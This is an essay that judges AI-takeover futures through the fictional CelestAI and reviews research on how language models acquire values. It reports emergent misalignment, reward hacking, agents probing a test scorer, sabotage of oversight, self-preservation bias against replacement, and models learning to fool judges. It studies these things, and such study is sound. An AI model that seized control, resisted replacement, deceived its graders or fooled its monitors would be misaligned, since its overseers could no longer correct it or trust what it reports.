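Collective self-government is a separate standard from personal autonomy, since a person can run her own life well in a country where she has no say in the laws. An AI takeover fails this standard almost by definition, but self-government comes in degrees. Magnus Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* that a democratic government is "mostly in power" in its society, while even the government of North Korea falls well short of being absolutely in power. An AI that held about as much power as an elected government would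 leave people a lot to decide among themselves. CelestAI lets people decide a great deal about their own shards, but they cannot stop it from taking planets.

People commonly care about self-government for two reasons, which can lead to different verdicts. Some, including Pettit, think that living under a master is bad in itself, even if the master is kind. Others value self-government because it lets people correct their mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that since the rise of agriculture most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, cruel punishment or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. A ruler who could never lose power might have kept such practices going forever. For those who care about correcting mistakes, an AI that could be persuaded by a good argument is much less objectionable than one that couldn't.

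Factory farming is a hard case for anyone who puts self-government first. Tens of billions of animals a year live in misery on farms, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human well-being over the last few centuries. An AI that seized power and closed the farms against the wishes of most voters might do more to reduce suffering than any government has. Someone who cares only about suffering would welcome this and someone who cares only about self-government would regret it, but most of us would probably feel some of both. A referendum that gave an AI permanent power would be difficult in a different way, because voters would be using their self-government to deny it to their descendants.

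MacAskill's own proposed standard is "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks a viatopia would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, accommodate many moral outlooks, keep many futures open, and make major decisions after careful reflection. Equestria fails by this standard even if everyone in it is delighted, because CelestAI will keep satisfying values through friendship and ponies after someone thinks of a better goal.

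### The survival of humanity

Survival seems the simplest standard, but it could mean the survival of individual people or of the human species. An AI could kill everyone alive and then raise new humans from frozen embryos, so that the species survived but no one now living did. Under CelestAI, nearly everybody uploads and, CelestAI claims, lives on, but the human species on Earth is extinct within a few decades. People who hope that they and their families will live should prefer uploading to Equestria over being replaced by new humans, though those who care about the human species as a form of life might not.

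This assumes that an uploaded pony is the same person as the human whose body the procedure destroyed. If the pony is only a copy, CelestAI has killed everyone who accepted its offer, and the pleasant lives in Equestria belong to somebody else. Whether a takeover with uploading counts as survival or mass killing could therefore depend on which theory of personal identity is correct.

How an AI defines "human" matters too. CelestAI finds an alien species that most people wouldn't consider human but that fits the definition in its program, so it uploads them as well. An AI that had learned its idea of a human from training might have an equally strange definition, perhaps one that includes the cheerful office creatures of AI 2027 and excludes some people.

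Human survival is also a low standard. People have survived in prison camps, and a future in which humanity lived that way for a billion years would be worse than one in which it died out. Survival makes most sense as a minimum requirement for a good future, and even then, someone who thinks very different beings could carry on what matters may reject it.

### What humanity would choose on reflection

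Instead of choosing among these standards, one could leave the choice to humanity. Yudkowsky calls this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. It means, roughly, what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. "Extrapolated" refers to working out these wishes from our present ones. "Coherent" means that the result relies only on the wishes that converge.

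A reader of Soares's essay on superintelligence objected that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) doesn't solve the problem of defining value, because it depends on whose wishes one starts from and how one weights them. Bensinger answered that Yudkowsky's proposal starts from all humans, and that equal weighting seems fine because it is simple and unlikely to cause much controversy. He added that the process could adopt a more sophisticated weighting if people preferred one on reflection. He described CEV as an informal account of how humanity might arrive at a full specification of morality, not the specification itself.

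Bensinger also predicted that a similar process starting from his brain alone would give the same final answer. He would want it to take everyone else into account, and his selfish wishes would use hardly any of the universe's resources. If everyone were like this, it wouldn't matter whom the process started from. But someone who still wanted his enemies to suffer, however long he reflected, would give a different answer. The more such people there are, the more it matters how much weight each person gets.

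Giving people equal weight also doesn't settle what to do when their wishes don't converge. Suppose that, on reflection, 60% of people would fill the galaxies with happiness machines and 40% would fill them with lives of friendship and effort. The AI could give the majority everything, give each group its share of the galaxies, or leave the galaxies alone because there is no common wish to act on. Bensinger replies that the process can be used to choose its own rules, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because making that choice already requires a rule.

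Animals, future people and digital minds have no votes at the start of the process. They count to the extent that humans, after reflection, would care about them. Bensinger expects humans would, but someone who thinks animals matter regardless has reason to want a standard that doesn't depend on human concern.

On reflection, humanity seems very unlikely to choose hooves for everybody or the destruction of inhabited planets, though it might well choose perfect health and an end to unwanted death. CelestAI never tries to find out what humanity would choose. It satisfies the values that people happen to have, or that it has given them, and it houses people in shards built around their separate tastes, where they are unlikely to grow up further together. After it has spent long enough changing people like Lars, even an honest attempt to extrapolate their wishes would start partly from values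 it gave them. Learning what humanity would want would therefore require starting from people as they were before the takeover.

### A scale of outcomes

In the same essay, Soares and Bensinger (2022) rate futures on a seven-step scale. They apply the scale to the whole reachable universe, except any parts that advanced aliens already defend.

| Step | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future realises at least 95% of its potential value. |
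| Weak Utopia | It loses more than that, but is at least as good as filling our reachable universe with computers that run "glorious merely-human civilizations". People there have more protection, more satisfying lives and more chance to realise their potential without anyone forcing them along a path, and far fewer bad things happen for no reason. |
| Pretty Good | It is worse than Weak Utopia, but at least as good as using those computers to run lives about as good and meaningful as that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022. |
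| Conscious Meh | It is worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, and it contains a lot of conscious experience. |
| Unconscious Meh | It has the same range of value as Conscious Meh, but contains little or no conscious experience. A universe full of tiny molecular squiggles would be an example. |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia. |
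| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physically possible. |

The names of the steps can mislead. If an AI gave ten billion people wonderful lives on Earth and left every other star alone, most people would call the result a utopia. But if more good lives make a better future, this one is far worse than a universe full of fairly happy people, so it falls below Pretty Good and into one of the two "Meh" steps.

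The scale also doesn't define value. Asked which definition to use, Bensinger said to go by one's own idea of what would be better or worse. Equestria can therefore receive very different ratings. It is at least Pretty Good if its inhabitants are conscious and their pleasure is what counts, but Unconscious Meh if uploads are not conscious, because nobody would be there to enjoy it.

The aliens were destroyed, but an empty universe has no aliens either, so their absence can't by itself make Equestria worse than an empty universe. To put Equestria in Weak Dystopia, a critic would have to count the killing, or the suffering of those who died, as an additional evil and think that it outweighs all the good lives that followed.

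### Where the verdicts on CelestAI part

The table below assumes that uploaded people are conscious and are the same people they were before uploading. Its first four rows cover only their lives and leave out the aliens.

| Standard | Verdict on CelestAI's world | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Good | People have perfect health and very little pain. |
| Present desires | Very good | People get what they want, including what CelestAI has led them to want. |
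| Desires formed without manipulation | Doubtful | Lars would have refused if CelestAI had left him alone. |
| A list of goods | Mixed | People have friends and things to learn, but limited autonomy and little knowledge of what CelestAI does elsewhere. |
| Self-government | Bad | Nobody can overrule CelestAI. |
| Survival of humanity | Mixed | Most individuals survive, but the biological species doesn't. |
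| Coherent extrapolated volition | Probably bad | On reflection, people would hardly choose compulsory ponies or the destruction of other civilisations. |
| Soares and Bensinger's scale | Anywhere from Weak Utopia to Weak Dystopia | The step depends on one's idea of value. |

Two people can reach opposite conclusions about Equestria because they use different rows of this table. People who use the same row may still disagree because they have different baselines. For example, one hedonist may compare Equestria with an empty universe, while another compares it with the future an aligned AI would have created. If they learn that nobody could have built an aligned AI in time, they may end up agreeing.

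Suppose both of them agree that Equestria is 30% as good as what the aligned AI would produce. One might still think that 30% of an enormous amount of happiness is plenty, while the other might think that losing the remaining 70% is too much. They have different thresholds for calling a future good, and learning more about what else was possible won't settle that. Someone who gives no credit to any world under a master would reject the 30% figure itself, because they judge futures by a different standard.

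These disagreements are easy to confuse. The reader who questioned Bensinger complained that anyone estimating the chance of a good future has to guess both what is valuable and how likely we are to get it. If one person says that a takeover has a 10% chance of going well and another says 60%, they may expect the AI to do the same things and disagree only about which outcomes are good.

### Good enough or as good as possible

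MacAskill and Moorhouse define a "best feasible" future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, a "near-best" future as one with at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least 50%. They measure value using gambles. If a 50-50 gamble between a near-best future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of some other future, then the near-best future is more than twice as good as that other one.

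Someone might settle for less, such as what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "common-sense utopia". In this future, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the view that such a future is at least mostly great "easygoing liberalism". The people living in it have little to complain about. Those who might have lived around other stars never exist, so they can't complain either, and it isn't obvious that we would owe them a life.

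The gambles also give some support to this view. If common-sense utopia has less than 60% of the value of a near-best future, then a 60% chance of the near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than common-sense utopia for certain. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this isn't intuitively obvious, and add that someone might hope for the gamble to happen and still think it wrong to risk other people's lives this way. But a person who wouldn't even hope for it in effect believes that common-sense utopia already has most of the achievable value.

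MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the easygoing view, partly because of scale. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a future confined to our solar system, at least if value grows with the number of good lives. Some theories deny that it does. For example, if a life has to be better than some positive level before it improves the world, a vast population of happy but very short-lived beings could make things worse. But this disagreement hardly supports the easygoing view, because a society that picked the wrong theory might lose most of the possible value, whichever theory was right.

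They also think that serious flaws are easy to miss. Common-sense utopia might treat its digital minds as property. Those minds might not suffer, and might even enjoy their work, but still be far worse off than they could have been. If digital minds greatly outnumbered people, most of the value at stake would depend on how those minds lived, and the contented majority of humans might never notice anything wrong.

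MacAskill gives an example in which we have an 80% chance of avoiding both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and the future we then get is 10% as good as it could be. Removing the remaining 20% risk would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% of 10%). Making the future after survival as good as possible would gain 72% (80% of the missing 90%), which is 36 times as much. This comparison depends heavily on the 10% figure, which easygoing liberals would dispute. MacAskill is unsure how much anyone can do to raise that figure.

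Someone deciding whether to resist an AI takeover that has already happened can reasonably ask whether the new world is good enough, since resistance could make things much worse. But for a laboratory that can still wait, more time and care might close the gap between a good enough future and the best possible one.

Hanna, CelestAI's creator, may have had little time. There are hints in the story that she foresaw most of what it would do and built it anyway, because she expected a worse AI to win otherwise. CelestAI does later stop another programmer's AI from releasing a plague that would have fixed every human face in something like a smile. Equestria is a much better outcome than that. But if Hanna could safely have waited another month, she might have saved whole civilisations by adding one more rule about aliens.

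## How an AI could acquire human-like values by accident, and the evidence that some do

Hanna wrote CelestAI's goal herself, but the developers of today's language models adjust billions of numbers in a network until its answers look right. Some of the resulting aims could be human-like, since the network learns from human writing and then from human approval.

### Characters learned from text

A language model is first pretrained to predict how a text continues, using a large share of what people have written. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how this could give it something like a personality. Suppose the text is a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. After training on enough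 texts like this, it can portray a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots.

In post-training, the developers then show the model conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, and make the replies they prefer more likely. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, think this mostly narrows down what kind of character the Assistant is. Each reply is evidence about the sort of character who would give it, and the model then plays that character in other situations too. If careful, patient answers usually come from people who are also curious and fond of company, the Assistant may become curious and fond of company without anybody asking for it.

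Some odd behaviour fits this account. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about a secret goal, it completed the sentence by saying the goal was to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from stories about AI. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the theory, adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

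In the best-known experiment on this subject, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The teaching material contained insecure code too, but a teacher who shows students a flaw isn't being malicious. The model therefore seems to have changed because of what the replies implied about the person writing them.

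Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when someone asked for quick ways to make money. Training on good advice didn't have this effect. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features, and found one they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. Training the altered models on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore their good behavior.

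In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four models with public parameters. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

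These models did acquire human-like values by accident, but the values were those of a villain. The result depended on the experimenters choosing training data that was consistently bad. When Wang and colleagues used natural, human-written text, they saw broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

Marks and colleagues also aren't sure whether the Assistant is the only thing in the model that has aims. The network may be like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own, or it may be like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for reasons nobody can see. If it is like the alien creature, the Assistant could be thoroughly kind, and we still couldn't infer from that what the creature would do if it controlled a galaxy.

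### Rewards for something close to what was wanted

Developers who want an honest assistant have to reward answers that a human or automated grader judges to be honest, because they can't reward honesty directly. These answers usually are honest, but sometimes a false answer convinces the grader and earns the reward. Training strengthens whatever led to that answer, and over many rounds the model may come to care about convincing people. That aim is very human-like, and it resembles the desire for approval that leads to the office creatures in AI 2027.

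*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a post about artificial superintelligence, argues that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, tends to distort even harmless-sounding aims. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". An AI that started out valuing a person's happiness might end up maximising the probability that the person is happy, and the surest way to do that could be to drug them.

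Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that gave high scores to inaccurate replies. The model saw only the scores and no examples of bad behaviour, yet it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on what it called a "bad boy" persona. A single number contains very little information, so the researchers suspect that the malicious character was already in the model and easy to bring out.

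That grader rewarded bad answers, a cruder mistake than most developers would make. In a more realistic test, models learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They didn't become broadly malicious, but they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It said the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their test's scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers.

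### Useful habits that become ends in themselves

People presumably became curious because curious ancestors found more food and avoided more dangers. But people now also value curiosity for its own sake, as when they do a crossword.

The same could happen to an AI. Suppose training rewards it for solving research problems, and it solves more of them when it explores a little beyond what each problem requires. Training then strengthens the exploring too, and eventually the AI explores even when it has no problem to solve. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that acquires something like curiosity and something like a conservationist's urge in this way. They expect observers to call these drives humane, though the AI might pursue its strange version of curiosity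 without being conscious, and might alter the humans it conserves.

The post on ruthless AI questions whether training favours such drives. A ruthless person who wanted only grandchildren could copy anything a loving person does to have many of them whenever it worked, and drop it when it didn't. So selection should prefer the ruthless person, or at best be neutral. In a discussion of the post, its author raises the obvious difficulty that people did evolve love and curiosity. He answers that evolution couldn't put a desire for grandchildren directly into the brain, and that humans aren't good enough at long-term planning to have made much use of one. He thinks neither limit would apply to a very capable AI in training.

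Existing models provide some indirect evidence. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models valued a situation only for what it was likely to lead to, using twenty small scenarios. Each had two starting situations that could lead, with different probabilities, to two final outcomes. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting situations only for their likely outcomes. If useful things had become ends in themselves, models should have valued some of them more than their likely outcomes justified. Twenty scenarios can't rule that out, but they give no sign that it is common.

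### Character training that partly misses

Some companies now deliberately try to give their assistants a particular character. Anthropic, for example, aims for human-like traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. The values of such an assistant are accidental only to the extent that the training fails to produce the intended character, so it is important to know how the training works.

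*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a public method for training an AI's character. The method starts with a "constitution", a list of about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous assistant's statement that it isn't afraid to tease gently. A large model is given the constitution and answers a set of questions in character. The smaller model being trained answers the same questions without the constitution, then learns to prefer the large model's answers to its own. It then writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Training on these texts makes the character more stable.

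The researchers trained three models on each of eleven characters, including a loving one, one devoted to human flourishing, and a saboteur who hides malice in helpful advice. In each test, a model silently chose between two traits from a list of about 150 and answered a question, and another model judged which trait it had chosen. The researchers ranked the traits using 25,000 of these answers. Training raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so the same constitution gave different models much the same character. The model that judged the answers had also supplied the training examples, which may have made the agreement look a little better than it was.

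The method mostly works, but unintended values could get in when a model writes about itself, because it adds things that the constitution doesn't contain. The researchers want these additions and hope they will fill in the finer details. A model trained to be relaxed restated its constitution as eight guiding principles, but it also wrote that "Llama" stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", which nobody had chosen. The next round of training used texts like this one. The acronym is harmless, but a model trained to love all living beings could equally make up a purpose for them in one of its 10,000 reflections.

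The wording of a constitution also matters. The loving character and the one devoted to flourishing both became less arrogant, but the loving one was gentler and more contemplative, while the one devoted to flourishing cared more about ethics and flattered people less. A developer who wrote "love" but meant "flourishing" would get an assistant that seemed close to the intended one despite these differences.

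### What models choose

To find out what values models have ended up with, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

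To test whether the choices were consistent, the researchers gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Each utility varies around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has a mean of 2, y has a mean of 1 and both have a variance of 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The preferences are consistent if the utilities correctly predict choices that the researchers didn't use to calculate them.

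Larger models had more consistent preferences. Small models often had circular ones, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

Some of the values look human. GPT-4o discounts future money the way people do, steeply at first and then more gently. Larger models strongly dislike outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, though some capable models are exceptions. Models of all sizes moderately like power that doesn't involve coercion.

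Other values would alarm most people. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare different numbers of lives saved in different countries, fitted a curve for each country, and used the curves to estimate how many lives in one country it valued as much as one life in another. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny having any such preference when asked directly. Favouring some nations and oneself is human-like too, but few people would rank the nations in this order, and an AI that ruled by these values would be bad for Americans.

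Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' values become more alike as the models get larger, even when different companies made them. They suggest that this is because the models learn from much the same text. If so, a developer who isn't satisfied with one AI's accidental values may not get very different ones by training a new one.

Newer work nevertheless finds differences between models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave 12 leading models 50 medical cases, ten times each, and inferred from their decisions which values they prioritized. After a further test in July 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the study concluded that these priorities are specific to a particular version of a model. A careful description of one version's values may therefore not apply to the next.

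### Whether models try to keep their values

Accidental values matter more if an AI resists attempts to correct them. Mazeika and colleagues had models compare outcomes, including some in which one of the model's preferences would later be reversed. Larger models ranked these outcomes lower than smaller models did, especially when the reversed preference was strong. The experiment measured stated preferences, and the researchers stress that it doesn't show current models actively resisting change.

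*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looked at how models respond to being replaced. Calling the successor a "competitor" raised their bias against replacement by 5 percentage points. Calling it a fine-tuned version of the current model (the same network after more training) lowered that bias by 8.7 points in ordinary models and 16.5 points in models that reason before answering. Telling models to be honest, helpful and harmless made no clear difference, and some bias remained even when they were explicitly told to accept replacement.

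The study's explanation is that models resist a break in their identity. But "competitor" also suggests a rival company, which an assistant might object to out of loyalty to its employer. It would also be odd for models that were mainly protecting their values to object less when they see the word "fine-tuned", because fine-tuning is what led GPT-4o to recommend bank robbery.

Perhaps they protect something other than their values. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) separates five things that a model could regard as itself: its exact parameters, its conversations and stored memories, the archive of its earlier versions, its long-term objective, and its stable preferences. The paper measures how often a model refuses in a scenario where a maintainer wants to permanently end one of these and leave the others alone, with no effect on cost or performance. An AI could fight to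 keep its memories but let anyone rewrite its preferences, or the reverse. Accidental values would be hard to correct only in an AI that protects its objective or its preferences.

### Answers that change with the question

A common objection to all these measurements is that rearranging the question can change a model's "values". *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models about cultural values and had them choose between versions of a cover letter. The models' expressed preferences shifted considerably when only the layout changed, for instance when a scale ran downwards instead of upwards.

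The order of the options seems to affect the answers most. Across four models and six sets of questions, *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that reordering the options cut the average consistency of the answers to 0.407, compared with about 0.8 when only the labels or the format changed. Consistency was 0.485 for questions with a correct answer and 0.328 for questions of belief, so the method is less reliable for questions of belief, which are the ones that matter here.

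The order of the options can also mislead anyone who measures the effects of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on collections of opinions and then measured how much they agreed with those opinions. In most cases, reversing the order of the options also reversed the apparent effect of the training. The models seem to have learned to favor a particular letter, so a developer who tested only the original order could wrongly conclude that an assistant had come to value fairness.

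Even the way researchers read a model's answers can affect which values it seems to have. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that differed in the last part of their pretraining. Which model seemed most inclined to flatter users depended on whether the researchers looked at the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers or at what it wrote. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values in a model's short answers and those in its long ones, which are what people mostly use models for.

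These results weaken the evidence from questionnaires more than they weaken Mazeika and colleagues' study, which tried both orders and compared hundreds of outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the study's rankings stay coherent when the questions are in any of seven other languages, when the phrasing and labels are different, or when unrelated text comes first. But the paper also argues that the setting in which a model works reshapes its preferences, and rewording a question doesn't test for that. A model could have one consistent set of values as a tutor and another as a trader.

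A model's choices may be a better guide to its values than its stated opinions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five wordings of each task and found that models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately between wordings, while their choices in tasks guided by a value hardly changed. The evidence is strongest that large models make consistent choices within a given kind of test. It is weaker that everything a model does comes from one set of values, which is what an AI in permanent control would act on.

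### Whether human data makes human values

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that pretraining makes alien values unlikely, and that aligned and unaligned AIs would probably have much the same pretraining. Human writing is full of ideas about what is worth having, and he expects those ideas to strongly influence an AI's preferences, even if the result doesn't match what people want. He accepts that an AI could understand human values without sharing them, but he sees little reason to expect one to want something as perverse as maximising paperclips.

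The experiments give Barnett some support. When training went wrong, GPT-4o behaved like a recognisable kind of bad person, and larger models have more similar preferences, as one would expect if those preferences came from the same books and websites. His argument is a reason to think alien values are less likely, but an AI with the values of a fictional villain would be little more reassuring than a paperclip maximiser, and the argument doesn't establish which human values an AI would get.

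Yudkowsky and Soares object to inferring an AI's values from its behavior. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that if an AI behaves nicely 95% of the time, we can't conclude that it is 95% nice, because there are many reasons to behave nicely in training. For example, an assistant that wants people to flourish and one that wants people to thank it will both give helpful answers as long as all they can do is answer questions, so no test of their answers will distinguish them. If they could rebuild the world, the first would look after people, but the second might replace them with something more grateful.

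Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would come to want things merely because it had read about them. People do pick up preferences that way, but the two guess that this is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. The persona experiments count somewhat against this view, since models do seem to take on traits from characters they have read about. The answers researchers have collected so far can't settle whether a model that portrays a kind character also wants what the character wants, and nobody has tested what a model would do with control of a planet.

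*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* accepts much of Barnett's picture for today's models. It argues that an AI can do impressive things in two ways, by imitating people who can do them or by searching for actions that will bring about a result it wants. Language models mostly imitate, and since most people aren't ruthless, the models aren't either. But the paper rejects the idea that imitation can lead to superintelligence. Humans invented language, science and industry without any examples to copy, and an AI that could do the equivalent would have to search.

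He illustrates this by imagining a sealed box in which millions of language models run in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. We then open it, hoping to find new sciences. To make progress, the models would have to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so they would need to select ideas by how well they served some objective. Over the centuries, more of their knowledge and behavior would come from that selection and less from human writing. He thinks little of their original niceness would remain in the end.

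In the discussion that followed, one reader thought there was a more than 50% chance that repeating character training as the AI learns would be enough to keep it nice, though he was more nervous about superintelligence. He noted that people also get better at pursuing ambitious goals, but often notice when success is taking them away from what they care about. For example, a scientist can badly want a discovery and still refuse to poison a village for it.

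The author replied that character training works only because models stay close to human writing. If people everywhere had always said "I'm gonna be honest" just before lying, training a model on a constitution containing a promise to be honest would produce a liar. The further a model drifts from its pretraining, the less developers can rely on it to interpret its constitution as they intended. They could use a separate judge that never changes, but he expects that the model would learn to fool the judge under strong pressure, and that weak pressure wouldn't be enough to pull the model back.

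This is a serious argument, but its first step, that imitation and search are the only two options, is less secure than the rest. When a reader questioned it, the author mainly said that he would have heard of any other promising approach. The argument is also hard to test. Another reader asked whether he would change his mind if models stayed decent once reinforcement learning dominated their training. He answered that it doesn't matter how much computing is spent on reinforcement learning, only whether it has made the effects of pretraining irrelevant, and nobody has an agreed way to measure that.

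The dilution might also be uneven. Selection might well preserve curiosity, since it would help the models in the box invent new sciences, but fondness for people would be of little use to them because there are no people there.

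## Whether missing one human value ruins the future

In a 2009 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single human value could make the whole future worthless, rather than a little worse than the ideal. If this claim, known as the fragility of value, is right, an AI that kept its curiosity but lost its fondness for people could be almost as bad as one whose goal is to make paperclips, even though it would still have most human values.

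### Yudkowsky's argument

In his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

The argument starts from the premise that human values have many parts. People want pleasure, but also friends, knowledge, freedom and variety, and no simple aim would produce all of these.

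Yudkowsky's next premise is that a mind can be very intelligent and still lack some parts of human values. Humans have these parts because of the particular way we evolved. An AI that lacked one, such as a dislike of repetition, would have no reason to add it, since it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had.

He also assumes that a powerful AI would push the world very far towards whatever it values most. A person who doesn't care about novelty gets some anyway, because the weather changes and neighbours visit. An AI that controlled everything could eliminate that novelty.

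The last premise is that without certain values, the others are worth little or nothing. Yudkowsky doesn't claim this of every value. A future without jokes, for example, might be worse but still very good.

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI with every human value except the wish for novelty. The AI works out the best possible day, perhaps one that people spend by a lake with friends they love, making a discovery, and repeats it until the stars burn out. Every repetition contains friendship, beauty and joy, but he thinks almost all the value is lost.

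Yudkowsky gives two other examples. An AI might value our best feelings but not what they are about, and so create the feeling of having helped a friend when nobody has helped anyone. This is Nozick's experience machine on the scale of a galaxy. Another AI might value everything we value except conscious experience, and go on making genuine discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He isn't sure that such a mind is possible.

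One objection is that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. An angler who never tried a new stretch of river would miss the best fishing. Yudkowsky replies that usefulness justifies only a limited amount of exploring. An AI with a million years could spend the first thousand trying out different days, then repeat the best one for the rest. It would have explored quite thoroughly, yet 99.9% of its history would be repetition. Humans, by contrast, want new things even after they have found something excellent.

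Competition might keep an AI exploring for longer, because an AI that stops learning could lose to one that doesn't. But an AI that has permanently taken over may have no competitors left.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the example in 2025, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, and said they don't consider it a plausible outcome. They argue that engineers skilled enough to give a superintelligence every good value except novelty would almost surely be able to stop it from acting before they had finished the job. They also deny that anyone would have to list every human desire and weight it correctly. They say an AI could in principle aim at whatever people are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser, but that today's methods are nowhere near good enough to build one.

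Their reason for dismissing the example assumes that engineers choose the AI's values. If the AI acquires its values by accident, no engineer's skill rules out a single gap. But there is little reason to expect training to miss exactly one value and get the others right. An AI would more likely lack several values or have distorted versions of them. The example is best used to test whether one omission would be enough to ruin the future, not to forecast what training will produce.

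### What happens to goods the AI ignores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical counterpart to Yudkowsky's assumption that a powerful AI would sacrifice whatever it doesn't value. In the paper's model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L.

The person's utility, U(s), rises with every attribute of the state s. The model represents limited resources as a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level, bᵢ. The robot's goal rises with every attribute included in it, so more of any of them always improves its score, and the robot keeps improving that score for as long as it can.

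Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the AI's goal will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the AI could reduce it further and use the freed resources for something its goal includes. They point out that this outcome may not be bad. For example, if the lowest possible level of novelty were already plenty, nobody would need to worry about an AI that ignored novelty.

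Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility u, however low, if at least one of the ignored attributes can fall far enough, the robot will eventually bring the person's utility down to u or below, whatever method it uses. This result holds if and only if, for every u, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u is compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u.

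One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the site starts with five units of each, for a utility of 20, and then maximizes only revenue and engagement. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, they fall to zero, while revenue and engagement each rise to about 7.1. Utility drops to about 14.1, a loss of 29%, which is serious but not ruin.

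The result is very different if the ignored attribute can fall much further. In an invented example, suppose we measure health, h, and music, m, from today's levels, and they share resources, so h + m can't exceed zero. Suppose also that utility is −e^(−h) − e^(−m), so each further loss lowers utility more than the one before. Today's utility is −2. A robot that maximizes only music will push health down to its lowest possible level. If that level is −1, utility drops to about −3.1. If it is −5, utility drops to about −148, and if it is −10, to about −22,000.

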